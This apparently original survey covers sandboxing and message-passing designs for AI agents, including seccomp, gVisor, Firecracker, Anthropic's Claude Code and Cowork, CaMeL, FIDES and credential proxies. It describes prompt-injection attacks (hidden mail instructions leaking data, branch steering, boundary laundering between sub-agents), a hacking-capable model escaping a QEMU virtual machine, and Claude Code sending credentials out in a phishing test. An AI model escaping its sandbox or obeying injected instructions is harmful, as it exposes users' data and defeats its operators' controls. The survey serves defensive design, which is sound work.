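*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) sorts agent sandboxes by where their boundary lies. Some rely on the host's own kernel, some on a language runtime, and some give the agent a separate kernel.

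A Linux program must ask the kernel for every file, connection and new process, using one of about 350 system calls. With seccomp, a launcher gives the kernel a filter before the untrusted program starts, and the kernel refuses any call the filter forbids. The filter can check which call the program is making but not which file it names, because the call contains only the name's memory address. Landlock fills this gap by having the kernel restrict the program to folders the launcher lists for reading or writing, and it can restrict network ports in the same way. Another Linux tool, bubblewrap, gives the program its own view of the file system with only the folders the launcher chooses. On macOS, the kernel enforces a written policy through Seatbelt.

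Some rules depend on values that exist only while the program runs, such as the address it is about to contact. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) handles these with a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The kernel pauses the system call and notifies the supervisor, which copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection itself. If it approved the original call instead, another thread in the program could swap the address before the kernel read it. The designer has to trust the supervisor, the agent runtime that starts it and the whole host kernel, since a flaw in the kernel's handling of any permitted call may let the program escape.

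IronClaw runs untrusted tools in WebAssembly. The runtime gives each tool a block of memory and prevents it from reading or writing anywhere else. The tool cannot make system calls. It can call only the functions its host supplies, so the TCB includes the runtime and every one of those functions. This technique suits small tools with a known purpose, but not a code tool that must run any Linux program. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that Amazon rejected language-level isolation for its Lambda cloud service for that reason.

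A container combines several kernel features. Namespaces give its processes their own list of files, processes and network interfaces, control groups cap their memory and processor time, and a seccomp filter blocks some system calls. Docker's default filter blocked only 44 system calls when Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift examined it in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (2020). A stricter filter would break software, since a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 system calls. The calls that the filter allows go straight to the shared host kernel.

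gVisor puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is an ordinary program written in Go. gVisor intercepts each system call and passes it to the Sentry, which handles most of them itself. For files, the Sentry asks another process, gVisor's Gofer, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry still cannot open files directly. Anjali and colleagues found that the Sentry may make only 53 different calls to the host kernel, or 68 if it uses the host's networking.

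A virtual machine runs its own complete kernel, which the host does not trust. When a program in a Firecracker machine sends data, its system call goes to this guest kernel, which writes to a virtual network card. The processor then hands control to KVM, the part of the host kernel that runs virtual machines, and to a Firecracker process that imitates the card. Firecracker imitates only a few devices, while QEMU, a general-purpose alternative, supports more than 40. Firecracker gives the guest a virtual disk instead of shared folders because its designers wanted to keep the guest away from the host's file-system code, which is large. A launcher called the jailer confines the Firecracker process in case the guest takes it over.

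### What isolation costs

The table combines figures from several studies. Blank cells mark costs that those studies do not report.

| Technique | Must be trusted | Code size | Start-up time | Other cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seccomp and Landlock, in Sandlock | Host kernel, supervisor | 7,000 lines, plus the kernel | 5 ms | 0.035 ms per exchange when the supervisor relays messages |
| bubblewrap | Host kernel, launcher | | 30 ms | |
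| WebAssembly | Runtime, functions it offers | Depends on runtime | Depends on runtime | |
| Docker container | Host kernel, Docker | | 260 ms | 24% lower throughput in a database test |
| gVisor | Sentry, Gofer, host kernel | | 200 ms | 2–5 ms per new connection; 20–40% on sequential file reads |
| Firecracker | Firecracker, KVM, host kernel | 50,000 lines, plus 120,000 for KVM | Under 125 ms | 3 MB of memory per machine |
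| QEMU | QEMU, KVM, host kernel | 1.4 million lines, plus 120,000 for KVM | About 50 ms longer than Firecracker | 131 MB of memory per machine |

Agache and colleagues measured Firecracker and QEMU, and Wang and Zheng measured Sandlock and Docker on a different computer. Wang and Zheng also list start-up times for bubblewrap and gVisor, but do not describe testing them. The other overhead figures for gVisor come from *Caging the Agents* (2026), an account of agents in healthcare. The figures are reliable enough to distinguish 5 milliseconds from 200, but not to rank Docker against gVisor.

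Start-up time matters most when every command gets a fresh sandbox. An agent that runs 30 commands a minute would spend about 8 seconds per minute starting Docker containers, or 0.15 seconds with Sandlock. Using one container per session avoids most of this delay. Operators can also keep spare machines running, as Amazon does. The average number of spares needed is the rate of new requests multiplied by the start-up time, so eight requests a second with a start-up time of 0.125 seconds need one spare.

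gVisor's cost depends on what the program does. gVisor's *Performance Guide* separates the cost of the extra layer, which is part of the design, from the cost of immature code, which its developers can improve. A program that waits for a model to reply makes few system calls and will hardly slow down. A program that opens thousands of small files will slow down more.

Permitting fewer system calls does not necessarily reduce the amount of kernel code that runs. Anjali and colleagues ran four kinds of test program and recorded which lines of the Linux kernel executed. The total was about 63,000 lines without isolation, 77,000 under Firecracker, and about 91,000 under both ordinary containers and gVisor. The host kernel should therefore stay in the inventory of trusted components even when programs are isolated. These results are not a reason to avoid isolation, because the test programs were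 well-behaved, and a hostile program without isolation could call any part of the kernel.

Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports that a model with strong hacking skills repeatedly escaped from an ordinary QEMU virtual machine but not from Firecracker, although it did crash the host. Anthropic's deployment guide rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent "with correct setup" and does not distinguish Firecracker from QEMU. The difference seems important for an agent that might attack its own sandbox. Prasakis leaves open how Seatbelt compares with a small virtual machine, because Seatbelt relies on the host's kernel but enforces a detailed policy there.

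### What to isolate

The code tool should be isolated first, because it runs whatever the model writes. Claude Code's built-in sandbox isolates only that tool. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's file tools, hooks and MCP servers still run directly on the host. A developer can isolate them from the host too by running all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine, but then they share that environment with the model's scripts. If the office assistant's mail tool kept its password there, a script might be able to read it.

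Giving each tool its own compartment avoids that problem. Wang and Zheng suggest that a tool server run each call as a separate process with its own policy. The office assistant's spreadsheet reader could then open the budget folder but not use the network, and the mail tool could contact the mail server but not open the folder.

Each user's session needs its own files, memory and running programs. Pirch and colleagues found that agents leaked one user's secrets to another, and they recommend a separate cache and tool workspace for each user. Reusing a sandbox can undo this separation. Lambda keeps a virtual machine running between requests to the same function, so data in memory can carry over. Agache and colleagues show this with a short program whose counter keeps rising from one request to the next. This is harmless when one customer owns the function, but if an office assistant reused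 a sandbox this way, one employee might find another's files in it. *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes an agent system that gives every job its own Firecracker machine, with only the channels the host opens.

Third-party extensions need their own boundary because their developers may be careless or hostile. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes IsolateGPT, a research system that separates extensions much as a phone separates applications, and lets them interact only through interfaces that require permission. IsolateGPT added less than 30% to the running time of most queries tested. Many products provide less isolation. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that MCP servers bundled with extensions run on the user's computer with the same permissions as any other program, which means no sandbox would contain a malicious one.

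### When separated data meets in one context

Suppose the firm runs the mail tool, the file tool and the code tool in three separate virtual machines. The assistant reads a supplier's message with the mail tool and the budget with the file tool, and the runtime adds both results to the same conversation. If the message contains hidden instructions, the model may copy the budget figures into a reply to the supplier, even though all three virtual machines have worked correctly and no tool has read another's memory. The model has become a confused deputy, a privileged component that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf.

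*Confused ChatGPT* (2026) finds a weakness in how ChatGPT connects applications. They can all write to one context, which has no internal partitions and no record of the source of each entry. Android, by contrast, runs each application under a separate identity and controls the messages between them. ChatGPT's shared context also makes it useful, since a user can ask for a trip that fits both a flight application and a calendar only because the model receives data from both.

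The developer can divide the context as well as the processes. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call a context that contains only the data it needs, with defined inputs and outputs. For the office assistant, one model call with no tools could read the supplier's message and return only an invoice number and an amount. A second call, which can send mail, would receive those two fields but not the message. If ordinary code checks that both fields are numbers, the supplier could still lie about the amount but could not hide a text instruction in either field.

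Wang and Zheng's sandbox can enforce this division at the process level. It connects stages with pipes and gives each stage its own permissions, so the stage that handles untrusted text can have no network access. They acknowledge that these permissions control what a stage can do but not what it writes into the pipe. A developer can also lose the benefit by trusting the first stage's output too much. Anthropic warns that an agent may treat a report from its own sub-agent as more reliable than the web page the report is based on.

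### Anthropic's three products

Anthropic's account of its products shows how the choice of isolation technique depends on the user. In the chat product claude.ai, the model runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a temporary file system for each session. The code cannot reach the user's computer, so the container mainly has to protect Anthropic's servers and isolate customers from one another. The drawback is that the model has no lasting workspace and cannot access the user's own files.

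Claude Code needs those files, along with a shell and usually a network connection. Its first version let the model read freely but asked the user before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, most of which were probably harmless. But users paid less attention to each request as the number grew, so an approval became weak evidence that anyone had read it.

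Anthropic then added a sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Commands inside it can write only to the project folder and cannot use the network by default, and they mostly run without interruption. Permission requests fell by 84%, which is a measure of convenience. Security also improved if the sandbox blocks what users were supposed to catch, or if users read the remaining requests more carefully, but Anthropic gives no figures for either.

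The sandbox's default settings also restrict reading less than writing. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold cloud passwords and login keys. The network restriction is therefore the main obstacle to a leak, and an owner who approves a new domain weakens it. The owner can add a second obstacle by changing the settings to block access to the folders that hold these files.

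Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic thought it unreasonable to ask them to judge shell commands. Cowork's first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine could reach only two folders on the disk, one chosen by the user and one for settings, and the user's credentials stayed outside it. Anthropic lists six isolation mechanisms, two of which would still work if the agent took full control of the guest system. A compromised agent could still damage the folder the user had chosen. The boundary also kept out the firm's security monitoring software.

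Anthropic reports that the established components, including gVisor, seccomp and the hypervisors (the software that runs virtual machines), held up in all three products. The failure was in a network proxy Anthropic had written itself, which let data leave through an approved domain. The proxy was probably much smaller than gVisor or a hypervisor, but a short program that few people have attacked may be riskier than a longer one that has withstood years of attacks.

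### Moving the agent loop out of the virtual machine

When everything ran in the virtual machine, if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and could not help the user find the fault. Anthropic therefore moved the agent loop, the program that calls the model and carries out its requests, onto the host. Shell commands and code the model writes still run inside the virtual machine. Anthropic says the move had minimal impact on security because the virtual machine still controls which files and network addresses this code can reach.

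That description fits the code tool, but other tools moved too. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that in local sessions the loop, file reading and writing, web fetching and local MCP servers all run directly on the device. The application's own permission code limits them to the connected folders and approved network addresses. In the first version, a mistake in the file tool could expose only the folders shared with the virtual machine, but now it could presumably expose any file the user's account can open. The move added the permission code, the file tool and the parser for the model's requests to the TCB for the rest of the disk, without requiring any new code in them.

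Moving the loop to the host also improves security. When the loop shared a machine with the model's scripts, a script that gained full control of that machine could alter the loop and any checks inside it. With the loop on the host, a script can't alter those checks unless it escapes the virtual machine.

A designer can get both benefits by separating the loop from the checks. The loop handles untrusted text and needs little authority, so it can stay in a confined environment, but the checks should run outside it because they need protection from everything the agent runs. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) is an extreme version of this design. It puts the agent in one virtual machine and its supervisor in another, and uses features of Arm processors to protect both from the host and from each other. The agent's machine has no network or disk of its own. It has two virtual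 devices, one for connections and one for files, and the supervisor's machine serves both. An attacker who controls the agent's entire machine, including its kernel, must still send every file and network request through the supervisor.

The TCB for these rules then no longer includes the host's operating system, but it does include the supervisor machine's own kernel, policy engines, device code and logging. The processor and its firmware remain trusted. In tests on a development board that approximates the real hardware, file performance fell by less than 15% and network bandwidth by half or more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect the bandwidth loss to have little effect on typical agent tasks.

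Cowork has since changed again, and new sessions now run in the cloud by default, with the loop and the code together in one temporary sandbox. All network traffic leaves through a proxy that the sandbox cannot reconfigure, and the login tokens for connected services stay outside the sandbox. If the agent needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop application checks that request separately. This is close to the arrangement that confines the loop and keeps the checks outside it, although the desktop application is still trusted to protect the user's files.

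### Who can grant an exception

Claude Code and the first version of Cowork also differ in whether any component can let a command run outside the boundary. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to confine each command. The model can request an exception by retrying a blocked command with the `dangerouslyDisableSandbox` parameter, and the user must approve the retry. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no component outside had the authority to let a command run outside the machine.

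The authority to grant exceptions matters more than the amount of added code when comparing Claude Code's sandbox with the first version of Cowork. Claude Code's sandbox adds less code because it uses a small launcher and features already in the operating system, while Cowork's virtual machine adds a hypervisor and a complete guest kernel. But an attacker may not need a flaw in Claude Code's sandbox if a tired user approves an exception. Against the first version of Cowork, the attacker would need a flaw in the hypervisor, or would be limited to the shared folder and whatever network access the virtual machine had.

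The two products also respond differently when isolation is unavailable. If a required package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. If the virtual machine fails in a local Cowork session, file and web tools keep working, but shell commands stop until it recovers. Cowork therefore still does not run shell commands without isolation, even though the agent loop has moved out of the virtual machine.

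An administrator can prevent Claude Code from starting without the sandbox and make it ignore the parameter that requests an exception. Anthropic says that developers can still add to the list of commands that run outside the sandbox, even when an administrator manages the other settings. The agent may also be able to create an exception for later. Anthropic offers a separate program that encloses the whole of Claude Code, and its documentation warns that a session with write access to certain configuration folders could leave behind a hook or an MCP server, which would run unconfined the next time the user started Claude Code without that program.

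Refusing all exceptions also has a drawback. Some MCP servers must work with a database or another program on the user's computer, so they could not run inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic moved all local MCP servers to the host, partly for this reason and partly because servers inside the virtual machine were hard to audit and broke when it was updated. A Claude Code user can allow one command to run outside the sandbox once, whereas a local MCP server in Cowork runs outside the virtual machine every time unless an administrator disables it.

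## Passing messages between the parts

Once the office assistant's tools run in separate compartments, an attacker who controls one tool can reach the others mainly through messages. The designer has to decide what a message may contain and whose authority the receiver uses when it acts on it.

### What a safe channel needs

Suppose the runtime asks the mail tool to send the budget summary to Dana. The message should follow a fixed schema that lists the permitted fields and their types, and the mail tool should reject anything else. Otherwise the model could add a `bcc` field that the developer never considered. Each field also needs a size limit, because oversized input can crash a parser or fill its memory.

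The mail tool must verify who sent a message. Any program can write "runtime" in a sender field, so the identity should come from the kernel or from a cryptographic signature. The message should also name its recipient, so that nobody can take a request approved for the calendar tool and replay it to the mail tool.

The channel should not rely on ambient authority, meaning rights that a program always holds and applies to every request, whoever made it. For example, a mail tool that can open any of the employee's files has ambient authority over all of them.

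A schema restricts the form of a message but not its meaning. If a subject line contains the words "forward the payroll file to this address", ordinary software will store or display them, but a model may act on them. Free-text fields are therefore much riskier in an agent than numbers, dates or choices from a short list.

Common channels differ in how much of this they provide:

| Channel | What the receiver must parse | What the receiver must trust |
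|---|---|---|
| Shared model context | Free text from every source, mixed together | The model's ability to tell instructions from data |
| Shared memory | Raw bytes that the sender can change during reading | The sender, unless the receiver copies the data first |
| Files | A path, then the file's contents | Folder permissions, and everyone who can write there |
| Local socket | A stream of bytes in a format the developer defines | The kernel, which can report the sender's account |
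| Remote procedure call | Named fields from a declared schema | The parsing library and the caller's credentials |
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Structured messages that contain free text | The server that wrote the text, and the model that reads it |

MCP messages have a fixed outer structure, but the tool descriptions and results inside them are largely free text, which the runtime usually adds to the model's context. A server can also change a description after the user has approved the tool. Zhang's Agent libOS guards against this by storing a fingerprint of the tool's specification and checking the specification against it just before each call, though this doesn't detect hostile results.

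### Access tokens and the confused deputy

Suppose the assistant's model is not allowed to read the payroll folder, but the mail tool runs under the employee's account and attaches any file the model names. If the model names `payroll/march.xlsx`, the tool opens the file with its own rights and sends it. The tool has no bug in the usual sense, but it is a confused deputy because it uses its own authority to open a file that another party named.

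A path check in the mail tool would require the tool to determine whose rights to apply and to interpret every path exactly as the file tool does. An access token avoids both problems. The file tool checks the policy, opens the budget report and issues a token for that one file. The runtime passes the token to the mail tool, which has no right to open files by name. The model can still output a request for the payroll file, but the file tool will not issue a token for it.

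Linux already supports something close to this. One process can send an open file to another through a local socket, and the receiver can then read that file even if its own account could not have opened it. A string such as `file_12` works as a token only if trusted software keeps a table of who holds which token and checks that table at every use, because a model can guess the string.

Zhang's tokens also record the permitted operations, the holder, an optional expiry time and a limit on the number of uses. A holder can pass on only the same rights or fewer. For example, the file tool could issue a token that lets the mail tool read the report once.

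Tokens for actions need the same precision. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) describes a user who approves a reply to an email. The approval lets the next send request through, whatever its arguments. An instruction hidden in the email makes the model send private data first. The monitor accepts that message, which uses up the approval, and then refuses the reply the user wanted. If the approval covers only the reply's exact arguments, the monitor refuses the injected message unless it is identical to the reply.

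### IsolateGPT's hub

*IsolateGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to put a strict channel between an assistant's applications. It gave each application a "spoke" with its own process, model and memory, whereas ChatGPT's applications shared a single context. The spokes were connected only through a trusted hub.

Suppose a user wants to email a file from a cloud drive. A model in the hub plans the task and starts the mail spoke. The mail spoke requests a file-fetching function from the hub but is not told which application provides it. The hub returns the required formats for the request and the answer, which include temporary identifiers that stop an application from faking a collaboration. The models never send or receive these messages directly. Ordinary code at both ends checks each message and drops any that do not fit the format.

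Code can check a date, a number or a web address, but the user has to approve free text. The hub compares the request with the plan it made before any application ran, and warns the user if the plan did not include that collaboration.

Wu and colleagues ran 1,598 attacks against IsolateGPT and a similar system without isolation. Without isolation, 20.2% of the attacks succeeded. In IsolateGPT, 7.6% led to a permission dialog, each with a warning. The defence then depends on the user refusing, but Claude Code's users approved nearly every request they saw. The tests included only attacks, so they don't measure how many warnings ordinary work would trigger.

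Both systems completed the same share of tasks that used applications. With one application, the average time rose from 32 to 39 seconds. With several, it rose from 30 to 65 seconds, mostly because each spoke's model makes its own plan. These times don't include any wait for approval. Model costs were 1.85 times as high on a sample of the queries.

IsolateGPT was not designed to protect an application from the content it processes. A hostile email could still take over the mail spoke's model, because the same model read the mail and chose the actions.

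### Letting a quarantined model read the text

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern, which separates those two jobs. A privileged model plans the task and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Trusted code stores the quarantined model's answer under a name such as `address_1`, and the privileged model can pass that name to a tool without reading the answer. The answer can also be a typed value, such as a date or a yes or no.

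An attacker who controls the text can therefore change an answer but cannot add an action. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that sends today's schedule to the user's boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the message's contents but not its recipient.

Dongol points out that a corrupted answer can depend on everything in the question, including secrets. If the office assistant gave the quarantined model a supplier's email and the budget and asked it for an address, the model might return `total-48200@attacker.example`. That is a valid address, and a message sent to it would reveal the budget total. The question should contain only the data needed to answer it.

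*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible version built at Microsoft. FIDES labels every tool result and hides it in a variable only if showing it to the planner would restrict later actions. The planner can therefore read trusted results and adjust its plan. When it needs something from a hidden result, it queries a quarantined model whose output must fit a schema.

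With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. Without policy checks, practical attacks got through, so hiding text was not enough by itself. When both enforced policies, FIDES completed more tasks than a basic planner, by 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with o1, a reasoning model. With the checks off, FIDES's extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3%.

### How CaMeL tracks each value

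CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, has the privileged model write its whole plan as a Python program before any tool runs. Suppose the employee types: find the auditor's address in Priya's latest mail and send the budget report to it. In simplified form, the planner might write:

```python
mail    = read_mail(sender="Priya", newest=True)
address = ask_reader("What is the auditor's address?", mail, EmailAddress)
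report  = read_file("budget/report.pdf")
send_mail(to=address, attachment=report)
```

A special interpreter runs the program. It tags each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before a tool call, a policy written as an ordinary Python function checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. The `ask_reader` line sends the mail to the quarantined model.

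The task produces the following messages. The file token comes from the earlier example and is an addition to CaMeL.

| Message | From and to | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | Employee to planner | Trusted because the employee typed it |
| The program | Planner to interpreter | Fixes the four calls and their order |
| Request for Priya's latest mail | Interpreter to mail tool | Policy permits reading mail |
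| Text of the mail | Mail tool to interpreter | Interpreter tags its source and readers |
| Question and text of the mail | Interpreter to quarantined model | The model has no tools |
| One address | Quarantined model to interpreter | Must be a valid address, and keeps the mail's tags |
| Token for the report | File tool to interpreter | Covers one file, for reading only |
| Address and token | Interpreter to mail tool | Policy examines the tags of both |

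The mail might also contain an instruction to send the payroll file to an outsider. The quarantined model may follow that instruction in its answer, but it has no tools, and the interpreter rejects any answer that is not a single address. The planner finished writing the program before the mail was read, and no line in the program opens the payroll file.

If an attacker has instead put a false address in the mail, the quarantined model may work correctly and still return it. The address is valid, and the program sends the report to whatever address the model returns, so without a policy on recipients the report goes to the attacker.

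A policy could accept only a recipient address that the employee stated. This stops the attack, but it also blocks the task when the address is genuine, because the employee didn't have the address and asked for it. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) instead treats an address from a tool result as ambiguous, even if it is on the approved list, and uses a second model to judge a small share of calls.

Asking the employee is another option. *PerMIT* shows the user the exact value, its source and the original request, and the approval covers that value for one named tool. The employee can compare the address with an old invoice or phone Priya, but someone who simply trusts the screen will approve a false address as readily as a true one. Each approval also covers a single value, not a combination of values. If the employee has approved this address for the mail tool and, on another occasion, a different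 file for the same tool, the assistant can send that file to this address without asking again.

### How labels accumulate

When a program combines two values, the result needs the restrictions of both. Costa and colleagues describe a confidentiality label as the set of people who may read a value, so the label on a combined value includes only the people who may read every input. Suppose the employee, Dana and Lee may all read the budget, but only the employee and Dana may read a particular email. The assistant may send a summary of both to Dana but not to Lee. If it adds a payroll figure that only the employee may read, it can no longer send the summary to anyone else.

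Trust labels work in a similar way, so one untrusted input makes the whole result untrusted. Models make this worse because, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes, they mix all their inputs. The safe choice, which Tether also makes, is to give the model's answer every label in the conversation. If the assistant reads a supplier's mail, every later request it makes in that conversation then counts as untrusted.

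The bluntest response is to withdraw the dangerous tools. Dongol proves, under stated assumptions, that an agent with a fixed plan leaks nothing extra through injected calls if, at the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. Withdrawing them later would leave time for an injected call. This approach would be useless for the auditor task, because the assistant has to send mail after reading Priya's message.

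Designers can also keep untrusted text out of the main conversation, as FIDES does by storing it in variables. Alternatively, they can let a person or program declare a value acceptable despite its label. Security researchers call this endorsement when it concerns trust and declassification when it concerns secrecy. FIDES offers a policy that accepts small values, such as a yes or no, because each can have only limited influence. But 20 yes-or-no answers can select among about a million outcomes (2²⁰), so such a policy should also limit the number of answers.

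Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found mistakes in CaMeL's own tracking. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer string, the string became trusted. The tracking also missed some information that leaks through a branch the program does not take. This example follows theirs:

```python
tmp  = True
rich = True
if balance > threshold: tmp = False
if tmp: rich = False
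if rich: send_mail(to="outsider", body="rich")
```

If the balance is above the threshold, `tmp` becomes false and gets a secret label. The program then skips the next assignment, so `rich` stays true and keeps its public label, and the message is sent. If the balance is below the threshold, `rich` becomes false and no message is sent. The outsider therefore learns whether the balance is above the threshold, even though no value in the message has a secret label. An attacker would first need to get such a program written, which is hard when the planner never reads untrusted text. Still, a designer who relies on the labels should not have to assume that every program is harmless.

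The third gap was outside the interpreter. When a plan failed, CaMeL tried again in an ordinary loop that carried no labels, even though the failure could depend on secret data. Each attempt could reveal one bit, so repeated attempts could reveal a whole secret.

Garby and colleagues responded with LLMbda, a small language whose label tracking they proved sound. Their agent, Randori, first tests its program on invented data, so that error messages from failed attempts carry no untrusted content. Its planner can also endorse particular untrusted values, but only before the program runs on real data.

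The labels and the code that propagates them belong in the TCB. Adopting CaMeL takes the model that reads untrusted mail out of the TCB for many rules, but adds an interpreter, its policies and every tool that assigns labels.

### What the protection costs

*SecureClaw* (2026) compares its own system with adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent, which checks tool calls against written privilege rules, on all of AgentDojo:

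| System | Attacks that succeeded, of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 |
| SecureClaw | 4 | 59 |
| Progent | 24 | 59 |

In one comparison, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed only half as many tasks as the other systems. *Agent-Sentry* reports a similar trade-off. CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks and Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3%, but CaMeL completed only 31.0% of tasks and took 26.6 seconds per run, while Agent-Sentry completed 95.1% and took 4.3 seconds. Both comparisons come from developers of rival systems.

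Garby and colleagues separated how much CaMeL's structure reduces task completion from how much its policies do. On AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, each run three times with GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 66.7% with its policy checks off and 37.5% with them on. Randori completed 75% with its checks on. The uncertainty is wide, roughly 19 to 27 percentage points either way, but completion also dropped to 37.5% with a second model.

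They also sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so fixing the plan in advance was normally enough to stop the attack. Only the other 47 really tested the labels and policies. A system with weak policies can therefore still get a high overall score on AgentDojo.

Randori let through two attacks in 1,296 attacked runs across three models. In both, the user had asked it to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. This is another case of the false-address problem. CaMeL's developers had encountered the same attack and placed it outside their threat model. Blocking endorsement stops the attack, but it lowered Randori's task completion rate by 10 to 13 percentage points with the two models that Garby and colleagues tested this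 way.

Other losses come from writing the whole plan in advance. If a tool result shows that the task needs another step, CaMeL can take that step only if the planner foresaw it. *PerMIT* cites AgentDyn, a benchmark of changing tasks, on which CaMeL completed no tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that click and type on a screen. These agents' plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, and about half of each plan was fallback steps that a given run never used. The adapted agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks.

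More branches also give an attacker more to choose from. In an attack they call branch steering, Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's website. The attack adds no new instruction to the plan, and it is hard to catch with a policy because a click at certain coordinates has no fixed meaning.

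### Messages from sub-agents

A large task may need several agents, with one delegating work to the others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether CaMeL still protects such a system when every agent runs it. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One sub-agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. Another sub-agent could send Slack messages and email.

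The database agent and the coordinator both correctly treated the planted text as untrusted data. The coordinator then put the summary into its written instruction to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its planner took the planted text as a trusted request and added an email to the outsider. The researchers call this boundary laundering. The messaging agent had become a confused deputy, although all three agents had followed their own rules.

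Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each call to a sub-agent two fields. The first holds the instruction, which the interpreter rejects if any part of it depends on a tool result. The second holds data, which keeps its labels and which the sub-agent's planner cannot read. For example, the coordinator would write "send the supplied summary to Julie" in the first field and put the summary in the second.

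Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a version of AgentDojo divided among several agents. On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark is probably too easy to show how well multi-CaMeL would resist a determined attacker. Multi-CaMeL also misses the same dependencies as the interpreter and does not prevent branch steering.

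On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, separate CaMeL agents had a task completion rate 21.6 percentage points lower than agents without CaMeL, and multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, the drops were 13.4 and 0.85 points. The researchers set no policies in either test, and policies could lower the completion rate further.

Zhang applies a similar rule to all messages between an agent's processes. Messages keep their labels on arrival, so an agent cannot make secret data public by handing it to a sub-agent and taking it back. Anthropic warns against the same mistake when it cautions against trusting a sub-agent's report more than the web page it is based on. The report should carry the page's label, however well formatted it is.

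A sub-agent's answer can also mislead without any attacker. In several AssetOpsBench runs, a sub-agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a nearby machine or period instead. The parent's program, written in advance, sometimes treated this data as if it matched the request. A developer can catch this by making the sub-agent return the machine and dates as separate fields and having ordinary code compare them with the request.

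## Placing credentials and network access

Before the office assistant can send the budget summary to Dana, one program has to supply the mail password and another has to allow the outbound connection. Each may have only a few hundred lines of code, so measuring the trusted code by line count would give them almost no weight. But an attacker who takes over the first can use the whole mailbox, and a mistake in the second can let data out of every sandbox behind it.

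### How a credential proxy works

A credential proxy adds the real key or password to a request after the request leaves the sandbox. NemoClaw's placeholders and NanoClaw's vault both work this way. According to Anthropic, Claude Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain (the operating system's password store) and gives the virtual machine a token with fewer rights that lasts for one session. Revoking that token does not affect the user's own login.

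Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, adds rules for issuing and using such tokens. For the office assistant, the two designs could combine like this:

1. When the task starts, a trusted broker issues a session token. The token covers only what the task's template, the employee's own rights and the firm's policy all permit, which here is one message to Dana within ten minutes.
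2. A program in the sandbox asks to send the message and attaches the session token. It has no mail password to attach.
3. The proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, checks the token and compares the whole request with it, including the recipient and the attachment.
4. The proxy adds the mail password and sends exactly the request it has just checked.
5. The mail server replies to the proxy, which removes any secrets from the reply and returns the rest to the sandbox.

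The trusted software should send exactly the request it checked, because the usual protections for tokens cover only part of a request. DPoP, a web standard, ties a token to a secret key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it without the key. But DPoP's proof covers only the web address and the type of request, so a program could still change the recipient after the check. Silverlock therefore requires the trusted software to freeze the full request first. The reply could also carry the password back into the sandbox, because some services repeat parts of a request in their error messages.

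The proxy prevents the assistant from copying a credential, but the assistant can still use the proxy to do anything the credential allows. If the credential allows sending mail to anyone, a hijacked assistant could make the proxy a confused deputy that sends mail on an attacker's behalf. The proxy also has to decrypt web traffic before it can add a credential, so it belongs in the trusted computing base (TCB) for the contents of every message it handles.

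Short lifetimes limit the damage if a token leaks. The token in this example expires after ten minutes. The security company GitGuardian found that most Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers instead use long-lived fixed keys, despite the protocol's advice. A thief can use such a key until someone replaces it.

### When the agent can read the keys

In a phishing exercise Anthropic ran in February 2026, a ready-made prompt led Claude Code to send an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. The agent had no such proxy, and the credentials were in an ordinary file in the employee's home folder, where Claude could read them.

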